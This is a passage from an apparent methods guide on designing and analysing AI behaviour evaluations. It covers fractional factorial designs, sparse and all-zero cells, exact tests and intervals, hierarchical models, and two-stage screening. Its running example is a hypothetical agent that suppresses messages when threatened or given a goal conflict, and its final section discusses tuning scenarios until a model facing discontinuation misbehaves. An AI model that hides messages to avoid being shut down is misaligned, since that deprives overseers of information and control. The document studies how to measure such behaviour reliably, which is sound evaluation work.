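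One half of the design can give a more precise estimate than the other if the outcomes in its cells vary less, but the evaluator would need to know beforehand which half to run. Even an evaluator willing to assume that the aliased effects are zero can do better with the full design by using Chen's method, which estimates the effect separately in each half and gives more weight to the more precise estimate. In a simulation where one half was much noisier, this reduced the estimated variance by about a third compared with the ordinary full-design estimate. Running both halves also allows a test of whether they agree. But using that test to choose the analysis can make the intervals too narrow, as can testing the interaction first.

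A fractional design reduces the number of cells to build, but not the number of runs needed. CADIO gives health researchers the same advice: a fraction needs exactly as many participants as the full factorial, and is worth considering with five or more factors if there are too many conditions to manage. Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, an experiment that tested six changes to the feedback that accompanies clinical audits. For logistical reasons, the researchers used 32 of the 64 possible versions among 638 health workers. They could still estimate all the main effects and two-way interactions if higher-order interactions were small.

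The cost of a cell depends on how the evaluator creates it. If each factor is a sentence that a script inserts or omits, sixteen cells cost hardly more than eight, so running only a fraction of them loses information and saves almost no money. Cells are expensive if someone has to write consistent emails and files for each combination, check that the agent can carry out the behaviour there and adapt the judge's instructions. Suppose a cell costs $100 to build and a run costs $10. Sixteen cells and 160 runs then cost $3,200. With eight cells, the same money pays for 240 runs, which lowers the standard error of a main effect from 7.9 to 6.5 points. That may be worthwhile if the aliased interactions are probably small.

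An evaluator can't simply delete the most awkward combinations, though. The rule selects cells on statistical grounds, so it may keep a combination that makes no sense as a scenario.

### A fraction of five model-training changes

Cells take especially large amounts of compute when each one requires training a new model. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small language model: an attention gate (G), a different optimiser, Muon (M), extra normalisation (S), a set of expert subnetworks (E) and a hybrid that replaces most of the attention layers (H). Testing every combination would have required 32 configurations. The study trained only the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on, each with two random seeds, for a total of 32 training runs.

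This is a resolution V design. The outcome is the model's prediction loss, so a negative difference is an improvement. The table lists the five main effects and the two largest interaction contrasts, with the interactions halved, following Yates's convention.

| Effect | Aliased with | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0983 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0506 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0365 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0194 |
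| G | MSEH | +0.0018 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 |

The second seed was valuable for measuring noise. With one seed there are 16 results and 16 coefficients, which leaves no spare results for estimating the noise. Sengupta first inferred the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most effects were close to zero. The estimated standard deviation was about 0.020 per run, and only E, M and H stood out from the noise. The repeated runs gave 0.0036, small enough to show that S and several interactions also differed from zero.

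Repeating the runs with a second seed did not remove the aliasing. Both seeds gave a positive contrast for the GM interaction, but the SEH interaction could have produced the same result. Likewise, the near-zero contrast for the gate could hide a real effect that the MSEH interaction cancels.

There is some evidence that at least some interactions among three or more changes matter here. The fraction doesn't include the baseline with every change switched off, but Sengupta trained it separately. Adding only the gate to that baseline reduced the loss by 0.019 with the first seed. If there were only main effects and two-way interactions, the contrasts for that seed would imply an increase of about 0.001. The gap of 0.020 is more than five times the estimated noise of a single run.

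Running only a fraction of the combinations also limits the recommendations the study can support. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss in the selected set with both seeds. It is unknown whether removing the gate would lower the loss further, because the design included no configuration with exactly four changes.

### A fraction that was left incomplete

These alias patterns hold only if the evaluator runs every selected cell. The study by Levy and colleagues shows what can happen when some cells are not run. The researchers varied eight parts of the retrieval pipeline, with two to five options each, giving 30,720 combinations. They estimated that running all of them would take over 40,000 hours of processor time and $600,000 in model fees. They used an algorithm to pick 242 combinations that would make the estimates jointly as precise as possible, a criterion called D-optimality.

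Their planned statistical model had 232 coefficients, for the average, the main effects and all two-way interactions. The design had 242 combinations, only 10 more than that. They ran 167 of these. They dropped 63 because a small separate test had found no benefit from an expensive way of indexing documents, and 12 failed. An appendix also mentions limits on how fast they could query the language model. Without the dropped indexing option, the statistical model still has 212 coefficients, more than the number of combinations they ran. Only 122 combinations had scores for the outcome in the main hypothesis, which was how well the documents supported the answers.

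Levy and colleagues could still test for interactions one pair of components at a time. The interaction that stood out was between the method of rewriting the user's question and the method of checking the answer. It seemed to explain 20% of the variation left after the other effects, with a p-value far below 0.001. But a reanalysis of 57 combinations that allowed for differences between the 43 test questions gave p = 0.37.

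In a focused follow-up, the researchers crossed all five rewriting methods with all four checking methods, for 20 cells, and held the other six parts of the pipeline fixed. They had planned 200 questions but completed only 43, with three seeds. The interaction was significant (p = 0.007) and explained 3.3% of the remaining variation. This percentage and the earlier one come from differently aggregated data, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the effect is clearly much smaller than it first appeared. The complete 20-cell design gave a more trustworthy answer about this pair than the larger, incomplete design.

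### Drawing a combination at random for every run

If a script can easily build any combination, the evaluator doesn't need a fixed list of cells. For each run, the script can include each factor independently with probability one half. The UK AI Security Institute's twelve-factor study drew its combinations at random in a similar way.

The difference between runs with and without the threat then estimates the threat's main effect. Other factors add noise but no systematic error, because the coin toss for the threat is independent of the coin tosses for the other factors. In the earlier example, where only B and C together raise the rate, the expected rate is 27.5% both with and without the threat, so the expected difference is zero, whereas the half-fraction gave a difference of 15 points.

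Random draws still produce some aliasing. With 160 runs, the typical correlation between any two factors, or between a factor and an interaction, is about 0.08. In a half-fraction, the correlation is exactly 1 for the aliased pairs and 0 for the others. Adding runs shrinks the chance correlations but does not change the aliasing in a fraction.

With many factors, however, most cells hold one run or none. The next table shows what to expect from 160 runs with two-level factors.

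| Factors | Cells | Empty cells | Cells with one run | Coefficients up to two-way interactions | Up to three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | almost none | almost none | 11 | 15 |
| 8 | 256 | 53% | 34% | 37 | 93 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 96% | 4% | 79 | 299 |

The evaluator can still estimate low-order interactions when some cells are empty. Even with twelve factors, each of the four combinations of threat and conflict gets about 40 runs, spread over random settings of the other ten factors. The interaction therefore has a standard error of about 15.8 points, as in the four-cell design. For a three-way interaction, each of the eight combinations gets about 20 runs, and the standard error doubles to about 32 points.

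Estimating all the interactions together is harder. With twelve factors, a model with all the three-way interactions has 299 coefficients, which is too many to estimate from 160 runs. A model that stops at two-way interactions has 79 coefficients and is feasible, but chance correlations between so many terms would increase the standard errors by roughly 40%.

Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) analyse this kind of design in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, taking it from laboratory experiments that apply many genetic changes at random. They assume that interactions above a certain order are zero. For a single round, they prove that including each factor with probability ½ is close to optimal for estimating the whole model, whatever that order is. For two-way interactions, the number of observations that guarantees accurate estimates grows with roughly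 the sixth power of the number of factors, although this is an upper bound and fewer may be enough.

An evaluator who wants the average effect for a known deployment mix may do better to set the probabilities to match that mix than to use ½. But if only one run in ten includes a conflict, that leaves about 16 such runs, and the estimate of how the conflict changes the effect of the threat (the interaction) becomes much less precise.

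Drawing combinations at random works worst for questions about one specific setting. Such a question compares two cells, and with twelve factors and 160 runs, there is a 92% chance that neither cell contains a run. The evaluator would then have to predict both rates from the fitted model, and the predictions would be only as reliable as the assumption that the omitted interactions are zero.

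## Cells with few runs, rare behaviour or repeated scenarios

The standard-error formula is unreliable for many behaviour evaluations because a cell may have only five or ten runs, the behaviour may never occur, and most runs may be repeats of the same few scenarios.

### The smallest cells that can give a significant result

Fisher's exact test compares two cells without using the formula. It takes the total number of suppressions as given and calculates how often chance would divide them between the cells at least as unevenly as observed. Suppose the evaluator makes 3 runs with the threat and 3 without, and the agent suppresses the message in all 3 threat runs and no others. Three suppressions can fall among 6 runs in 20 ways, only one of which puts them all in the threat runs. The opposite split is equally extreme, so p = 2/20, or 0.10. No other result is more extreme, so with 3 runs per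 cell the test can never reach significance at the 5% level.

| Runs in each cell | Smallest possible p-value | Fewest suppressions that are significant against none in the other cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | no number is enough |
| 4 | 0.029 | 4 (p = 0.029) |
| 5 | 0.008 | 4 (p = 0.048) |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 5 (p = 0.033) |
| 40 | far below 0.00001 | 6 (p = 0.026) |
| 80 | far below 0.00001 | 6 (p = 0.028) |

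With 10 runs against 10, a result of 0 against 4 gives only p = 0.087.

The last column barely changes as the cells grow. If the threat has no effect, each suppression is about equally likely to fall in either cell, so the p-value for *k* suppressions that all fall in one cell is close to 2 × (½)*ᵏ*, which first drops below 5% at *k* = 6. For rare behaviour, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of suppressions, and extra runs help only if they produce more of them. If the agent suppresses 2% of messages under threat and none otherwise, 80% power requires about 395 runs in each cell. With 80 runs in each, the rate under threat would have to be about 10% for the same power.

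Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, and in small cells usually far below. If two cells have 10 runs each and the same true rate of 20%, it gives a false positive less than 1% of the time. This strictness lowers the test's power. In the sixteen-cell design, it would detect a rise from 20% to 50% between two cells in about 13% of evaluations, half the figure from the standard-error formula. The mid-p value, a common compromise, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It reduces the 0.087 above to 0.043 but doesn't guarantee the 5% limit.

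### When the behaviour never occurs

An agent that sometimes suppresses messages can still produce a cell with no suppressions. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no suppressions in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs without a suppression | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
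| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 80 | 4% |
| 299 | 1% |

A clean cell of 10 runs is therefore compatible with suppression in a quarter of all deployments.

Rates near zero also make it hard to see what changes them, which is known as a floor effect. Suppose the agent follows Truth 2 on the odds scale, so that the threat multiplies the odds of suppression by four when there is a conflict and does nothing otherwise. If the starting rate is 0.5% instead of 20%, the four rates are 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 2%. With 40 runs per cell, there is about a 25% chance that none of the 160 runs shows suppression. Fisher's test would almost never find the effect of the threat under conflict, although the same odds ratio was easy to detect at the original rates.

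If the behaviour appears in none of the four cells, an evaluator cannot conclude that the factors have no effect or that they don't interact. A factor that lowers the rate, such as a statement about human review, is even harder to study when the starting rate is already near zero. Scenarios with a higher starting rate avoid this problem, but tuning them until the behaviour appears creates a selection problem.

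Rules for ending an evaluation early need extra care when rates are near zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating an item once the uncertainty about its rate is small enough. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop. In nine tests, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs with little change to the scores. But the lowest rate in those tests was about 5%, so they did not trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

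### An all-zero cell in a logistic regression

Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds. The odds in a cell without suppressions are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A model that gives each cell its own rate, as the long model does, then has no finite best estimate, a problem called separation. The software may stop with a warning or print a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, which makes a strong effect look non-significant.

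Suppose each of the four cells has 40 runs. Without a conflict, the threat raises the number of suppressions from 0 to 3, an increase of 7.5 percentage points in the rate. With a conflict, it raises the number from 4 to 14, an increase of 25 points. On the odds scale, the zero count makes the threat's effect without a conflict infinite, and this alone makes the conflict appear to weaken the effect.

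The simplest remedy is to add a small amount, in every cell, to both the number of runs with a suppression and the number without one. The next table shows how much the choice of amount matters.

| Amount added | Odds ratio for the threat, no conflict | Odds ratio, conflict | Second ratio divided by first | Interaction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 4.8 | 0 | 17.5 |
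| 0.1 | 33.5 | 4.8 | 0.14 | 17.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0.59 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.95 | 16.7 |

Adding one half to each count gives the same answer as Firth's penalised regression, a standard method for separated data, when the model has a separate rate for each cell. On the odds scale, the interaction ranges from very strong to almost absent, depending on the amount added. The data can't show how strong it is, because with one half added, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.02 to 15. The interaction in percentage points hardly changes with the amount added, which is a practical reason to prefer that scale when a cell is all zeros.

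We can also test the interaction exactly on the odds scale by holding fixed the total number of suppressions in each setting and the total under threat. In this example, those totals allow only four outcomes, and the observed one is the most likely, so the p-value is 1.

### How the prior enters

Adding any amount *c* from the table to both counts gives the posterior mean rate under a Beta(*c*, *c*) prior, which acts like *c* imaginary suppressions and *c* imaginary clean runs. These hardly affect the estimate when there are many real runs, but in a cell of 10 they can determine the result.

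The upper limit for 10 clean runs is 24% under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible. It falls to 15% under Beta(1, 9), whose average is 10%, and to under 3% under Beta(1, 99), whose average is 1%. Compared with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 99) has the same effect as adding 98 clean runs that never took place, so an evaluator who uses it to call an agent safe is relying on the prior rather than the test.

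Exact tests also depend on a prior, though less visibly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a 1969 result that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with an extreme prior, under which one system always succeeds and the other always fails. For 0 suppressions against 4 in cells of 10 runs, this prior gives a 95.7% probability that the threat raises the rate. Uniform priors give 98.2%, and Beta(1, 9) priors give 97.7%. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is not, because the observed difference is 40 points and the average estimate is 33 points under uniform priors and 20 under Beta(1, 9).

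### Which intervals work for small evaluations

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when every result in a cell is zero. Bowyer and colleagues tested this and other common intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior performed well.

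The Wilson interval avoids the collapse to zero width because it calculates the standard error for each candidate rate, not just for the observed one. For 0 suppressions in 10 runs, it extends from 0% to 28%. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is almost the same, and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which tends to be too wide, extends to 31%. The simulation gave the Bayesian interval an advantage because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution as its prior. But when they were drawn from other distributions, its coverage was still generally at least as good as the usual interval's.

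In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a broader set of simulations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. For the difference between two conditions tested on the same items, Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary pair to each kind of disagreement. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. No bootstrap interval for such differences reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

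Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. That limit is a convention only loosely based on the simulations, but the cells of 10 in the sixteen-cell design would fall below it. Under that limit, they could be used only in averages over several cells, as in a main effect.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated attempts, advises declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. This rule is too strict for comparing cells. If both cells have similar standard errors, the difference must be 2.8 of its standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which requires about 1.7 times as many runs for the same power. Using an interval for the difference itself avoids the need for these extra runs.

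### Why repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence

These intervals assume that every run adds new information about the rate being estimated. Eighty runs of one email scenario give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves with that email, but they are closer to one observation than to eighty if the question is whether threats make the agent suppress messages in general. The agent may be reacting to the name of the new supplier or to an odd sentence rather than to the threat. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists pseudoreplication, which means treating such dependent outputs as independent, as a common failure in research on language models.

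*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much precision a score loses when school mathematics problems share templates. Over repeated draws, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of 10 templates. About three-quarters of the variation in success was between templates, so another variant of the same template added little information. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10.

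The loss is smaller when the sources resemble one another. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, only about 3% of the variation was between code repositories, and drawing 40 tasks from 2 repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Evaluators therefore need to know how much results vary between sources, and Qiu found that they can estimate this from earlier results. Data from 10 earlier systems predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%, when tasks came from at least two repositories.

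A comparison of two conditions is less vulnerable than a single rate if both conditions use the same scenarios. Differences in how often each scenario produces suppression then cancel, and only differences in the effect of the threat remain. Let *S* be the number of scenarios, *n* the number of runs per condition, divided equally among them, and σ² the variance of a single run within a scenario. If the true effects vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average effect is

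√[τ²/*S* + 2σ²/*n*].

More repeats reduce only the second term. The table uses 80 runs per condition, a run variance of 0.2 and effects with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Scenarios | Runs per condition in each | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | False positives if the analysis treats runs as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 12.7 points | wider than the whole scale | 28% |
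| 8 | 10 | 8.8 points | ± 21 points | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 7.8 points | ± 16 points | 8% |
| 80 | 1 | 7.3 points | ± 14 points | 6% |

The intervals come from a t-test on the effects, calculated one per scenario. Two scenarios give only one degree of freedom, so the interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.4 for eight scenarios. The last column is for the case where threats have no effect on average. With two scenarios, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 10.6 points.

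Resampling cannot make up for having too few scenarios. In Qiu's study, bootstrap intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. Resampling repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one. Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when there are few groups, and asks researchers to report how many groups they had.

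The first term disappears if the evaluator cares only about the scenarios tested, for instance because an agent will see exactly those two emails. If the scenarios tested are a large share of a limited set, the term shrinks by that share. Without such corrections, Qiu's predictions were off by 13% to 35%.

### More cells, more scenarios or more repeats

The table favours 80 scenarios with one run per condition, but writing scenarios costs money too. If scenarios and runs have separate costs, the best number of runs per condition in each scenario is

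(σ/τ) × √(cost of a scenario ÷ cost of a run).

Suppose a scenario costs $100 to write, including the versions with and without the threat, and a run costs $10. The formula gives about 9 runs. With $2,400 to spend, the evaluator could choose among these options:

| Scenarios | Runs per condition in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 220 | 12.2 points |
| 8 | 10 | 160 | 8.8 points |
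| 20 | 1 | 40 | 14.5 points |

The most precise design has neither the most runs nor the most scenarios. If a script can produce varied scenarios with almost no effort, it is best to run each scenario once per condition.

An evaluator can add factors without using fewer scenarios, as long as each scenario appears in every cell. Eight scenarios with 5 runs in each of four cells use 160 runs and estimate the main effect of the threat with the same 8.8-point error as the two-cell design. Ten scenarios with a single run in each of sixteen cells also use 160 runs, and the error is 8.5 points. This last design has no repeats, so the evaluator can't tell how the agent behaves in any one cell of any one scenario.

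Giving each cell its own scenarios makes the estimate of the main effect much less precise than sharing scenarios across cells. Suppose base rates differ between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the threat has the same effect in all of them. If each of the four cells has two scenarios of its own, the standard error of the main effect is 15.8 points. If the cells share all eight scenarios, it is 7.1 points.

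The precision of an interaction estimate depends more on the total number of runs. In the four-cell design with a run variance of 0.2, run noise alone gives the interaction a standard error of 14.1 points. If the interaction also varies between eight scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error rises only to 15.1 points. Spreading the same runs over more scenarios would therefore barely help, and only more runs would make the estimate much more precise.

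### What five runs per cell can detect

In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) studied the number of repeats in research that asks language models the same question several times and counts the brands they recommend. Several such studies used five repeats. To find the statistical power of five repeats, Żatuchin simulated one model answering one prompt under two conditions, with 20,000 simulated experiments for each setting.

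The measure of effect size was Cliff's delta, the probability that a random answer from one condition names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it names fewer. With five runs per condition, the power to detect a large effect (0.474) was 0.15 to 0.19 with a rank-based test and 0.17 to 0.23 with a t-test. Reaching a power of 0.80 took 15 to 25 runs for a large effect and at least 30 for a medium one.

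These are simulated counts of brands, not yes-or-no behaviours, but a calculation for suppression gives a similar result. With yes-or-no outcomes, Cliff's delta is the difference between the two rates. Fisher's test on 5 runs against 5 has about 21% power if the threat raises suppression from 20% to 67%, and 7% power if the rise is from 20% to 50%.

Some caution is warranted with this paper because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells the method, and the first version mistakenly reported results from synthetic data. The corrected version withdraws those results and the fixed recommendations for the number of runs. The power figures above come from a new simulation.

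Five runs per cell are sometimes enough. In Żatuchin's simulation, which pooled eight prompts and three models, three runs per condition in each combination gave each test 72 runs per condition, which was usually enough to detect medium and large effects. The simulation doesn't show how much power would fall if the effect differed between prompts. The number of runs needed also depends on the comparison. With five runs, the reliability of distinguishing between 250 different questions was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for five wordings of a single question it was 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52.

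### Hierarchical models for nested runs

With few runs in each scenario, an evaluator can analyse every scenario separately, which gives very noisy estimates, or merge all the runs, which ignores the differences between scenarios. Hierarchical models offer a compromise. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian framework and software for evaluations in which repeated runs belong to items, items to subdomains and subdomains to broader domains. For the suppression example, such a model could be

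log-odds of suppression in scenario *j* = α + *uⱼ* + (β + *vⱼ*) × threat.

Here α sets the typical base rate and β the typical effect of the threat, while *uⱼ* and *vⱼ* are scenario *j*'s departures from them. The model assumes that these departures come from distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each distribution from the data. The model needs *vⱼ* because, without it, the threat would be assumed to have the same effect in every scenario, and the interval for β would usually be too narrow.

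The model pulls each scenario's estimate towards the average, a process called partial pooling. In percentage points, the calculation is the same as for shrinking an interaction towards its prior. With 10 runs per condition and a run variance of 0.2, the estimated effect for one scenario has a standard error of 20 points. If true effects vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the scenario's own data get a weight of 0.36. If the average effect is 30 points, an observed effect of 60 points shrinks to about 41.

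Partial pooling also gives a finite estimate for a scenario with no suppressions, because the estimate draws on the other scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of its *HiBayES* framework includes an example using GAIA, a set of agent tasks that models tended to solve either always or never. The best-fitting statistical model used a beta-binomial distribution, which allows more variation than independent runs with a fixed rate would produce. Buran and Čadek likewise found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that this distribution fitted repeated results much better on a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark.

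Some human trials of AI assistance also use hierarchical models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared models that treated five laboratory tasks separately with models that partially pooled them. The researchers chose a partially pooled model based on how well it predicted data left out of the fit.

Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models remain stable with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, supports this with results from an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning shifted only a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap of whole groups. Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because pulling them towards an average or a prior makes them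 steadier even when that average or prior is wrong.

The prior matters most for the spread of the effects, because two scenarios give almost no information about how much effects vary between scenarios. The prior therefore largely determines the width of the interval for β. The evaluator should also show this result under several priors, for example with typical spreads of 5, 15 and 30 points. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that HiBayES does not model how the system will be used. HiBayES estimates apply to a population of scenarios like those in the test, which may differ from the situations the agent meets in deployment.

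## Splitting the budget between screening and confirmation

A two-stage plan lets an evaluator make some runs before deciding which factors matter, which isn't possible when the whole budget is spent at once. In the first stage, screening, the evaluator makes a few runs in every cell of a factorial design. In the second stage, confirmation, the evaluator spends the rest of the budget on a focused comparison of the factor that looks most promising, using only new runs.

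### A worked split of 160 runs

Suppose Truth 2 holds, so the suppression rate is 50% with both threat and goal conflict and 20% otherwise. The evaluator uses 64 runs for screening, with 4 in each of the sixteen cells. The other 96 runs are for confirmation. All of them include a goal conflict, with 48 under threat and 48 without it.

In the screen, the main effect of the threat is 15 points with a standard error of 10.7, so the estimate divided by its standard error (*z*) averages about 1.4. At the usual 5% threshold, which requires *z* above 1.96, the threat passes only about 29% of the time. A screen can use a lower cutoff because a factor that passes by chance is tested again in the confirmation runs. With a cutoff of 1, the threat passes about 66% of the time, and a factor with no effect passes about 16% of the time.

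Confirmation then compares 50% with 20%. The standard error is 9.2 points, which gives about 90% power. The chance of passing both stages is the chance of passing screening multiplied by the chance of passing confirmation.

| Plan for 160 runs | Chance of detecting the threat's effect under Truth 2 |
|---|---|
| Two cells of 80, conflict present | 99% |
| Four cells of 40, effect of the threat with a conflict | 84% |
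| Sixteen cells of 10, main effect of the threat | 60% |
| Screen with *z* above 1, then confirm with a conflict | 59% |
| Screen with *z* above 1.96, then confirm with a conflict | 26% |
| Two cells of 80, conflict absent | 5% |

An evaluator who only wants to know about the threat should therefore not screen for it. Running four cells at once works better and doesn't require choosing whether to include the conflict.

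The two-stage plan does require that choice, and the 59% figure assumes the evaluator chooses correctly. If the evaluator picks the setting where the threat appeared to have the larger effect in the screen, the choice is correct about 92% of the time, and the overall chance of success falls only to about 55%. If the evaluator chose at random, it would be about 30%, because half of the confirmations would compare two cells that both have a rate of 20%.

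Screening is more useful when the evaluator has no particular factor in mind. Suppose the evaluator follows up whichever of the four factors has the largest main effect in the screen, using the setting where that effect looked larger. Under Truth 2, the threat or the conflict has the largest effect in about 88% of screens, and screening and follow-up together confirm a real effect about 73% of the time. Testing all four main effects at once on 160 runs, with a correction for four tests, would find at least one of the two real effects about 61% of the time.

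The exact split makes little difference as long as neither stage is very small:

| Screening runs | Confirmation runs | Threat passes with *z* above 1 | Power of confirmation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 50% | 96% | 48% |
| 64 | 96 | 66% | 90% | 59% |
| 80 | 80 | 72% | 84% | 60% |
| 96 | 64 | 76% | 76% | 58% |

Following up several factors leaves fewer runs for each, which lowers power. If the evaluator divides the 96 runs between two factors, each with its own pair of cells, the power to detect the threat's effect falls from 90% to 63%. With 24 runs in each of the four cells, the interaction test of whether the conflict changes the threat's effect has only about 40% power.

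### Why confirmation needs fresh runs

An evaluator can't confirm a result with the same runs that suggested it, because they picked the result for looking large in those runs. Suppose that none of the four factors has an effect and the evaluator follows up the largest estimated main effect, whatever its direction. Testing that effect on the 64 screening runs gives a false positive about 19% of the time, compared with about 11% for the screening and confirmation runs pooled and the intended 5% for the confirmation runs alone.

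The screening runs also tend to overestimate the effects that pass the screen. If every true rate is 20%, the threat has no effect, but when it passes with *z* above 1, its estimated effect in those runs will average 15 points, as large as its real main effect under Truth 2.

The rule has an exception when the threat was the only candidate from the start. The screen can then only end the evaluation early, so pooling the runs does not raise the false-positive rate. The pooled estimate will still tend to be too high, and under Truth 2 it would mix the main effect from the first stage with the simple effect from the second.

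Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, reports two effects that disappeared with more data. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code but loses the original variable names, and a language model can suggest new ones. Asjad removed parts of the decompiler's output, including the prefix that shows a variable's type, to see which parts helped the model. The outcome was the similarity between the suggested and original names, on a scale where about 0.2 separates chance from a good synonym.

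| Functions tested | Benefit of the prefixes with 12 functions | Benefit with all functions |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook functions | +0.054 (p = 0.021) | −0.005 (p = 0.65), 25 functions |
| Newly written functions | +0.031 (p = 0.034) | +0.019 (p = 0.123), 20 functions |

The full sets include the original 12 functions, so the added ones are more informative. Subtracting the originals gives an average of about −0.06 for the 13 added textbook functions and almost exactly zero for the 8 added newly written ones. Neither effect was one of Asjad's planned primary contrasts, and neither would have remained significant after correction for the six contrasts tested.

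### Three phases in a pathology study

Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, used a staged plan for a real evaluation. Scans of tissue slides are too large for a language model, so researchers give it small image patches. The study tested 72 combinations of patch size, magnification, number of patches, and whether GPT-5 saw all the patches together or judged each one separately, with the separate judgments combined by majority vote.

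The first phase ran all 72 on only 100 slides, 20 from each of five datasets. Several patterns appeared, but Weihrauch and colleagues carried forward only the advantage of showing all patches together, which was the largest and most consistent. They treated the others as exploratory because, with so few slides, those patterns might have been noise.

In the second phase, they tested that advantage on the full benchmark of 934 questions, holding the other three factors fixed. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, by 2 to 12.5 percentage points. About a ninth of the benchmark was the 100 slides already used in screening, but this share is too small to explain such consistent gains. They then varied the other three factors on the same benchmark. They chose the best setting for each dataset and scored it on the same questions, which makes its accuracy look somewhat too high.

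Weihrauch and colleagues addressed this problem in a third phase, with 185 slides from a new source and two additional models. They compared the usual patches with a single compromise setting of larger patches at lower magnification. For GPT-5, the compromise had raised accuracy by 15.7 points on the original cancer-type dataset, but it raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on the new slides, where each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 3 points. The other two models gained 7.2 and 23.4 points. The new slides posed a different classification task, so selection may explain only part of GPT-5's smaller gain. The held-out results are strong evidence for the compromise setting in one model and weak evidence in the other two.

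In the screening phase, the effect of patch size on prostate cancer grading seemed to depend on whether the model saw the patches together. The later phases could not test this interaction because they dropped the majority vote as a factor, since it cost about ten times as much per slide.

### Tuning a scenario until the behaviour appears

Evaluators often do a kind of screening before the experiment officially begins. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they had to modify them to elicit some. They think this is common in research on misaligned behaviour and acceptable for showing that a safeguard can fail. But it can make a comparison between conditions circular.

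Their example starts with a scenario in which the model faces discontinuation and behaves well. The researchers adjust the scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and find less misbehaviour. Misbehaviour would probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers selected the scenario for its high rate of misbehaviour with the threat present. This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

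Fresh runs do not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose the agent is so sensitive to wording that one in ten versions of the scenario produces suppression in 40% of runs and the others in none, with or without a threat. The evaluator writes versions that include the threat until one produces suppression. Removing the threat changes the wording, and if the new wording has the same one-in-ten chance of producing suppression, the expected rate falls from 40% to 4%. The expected difference is 36 points even though the threat has no effect, and a thousand new runs of both versions would only make the estimate more precise. If the new wording kept the 40% rate half of the time and had a one-in-ten chance of it otherwise, the expected difference would still be 18 points.

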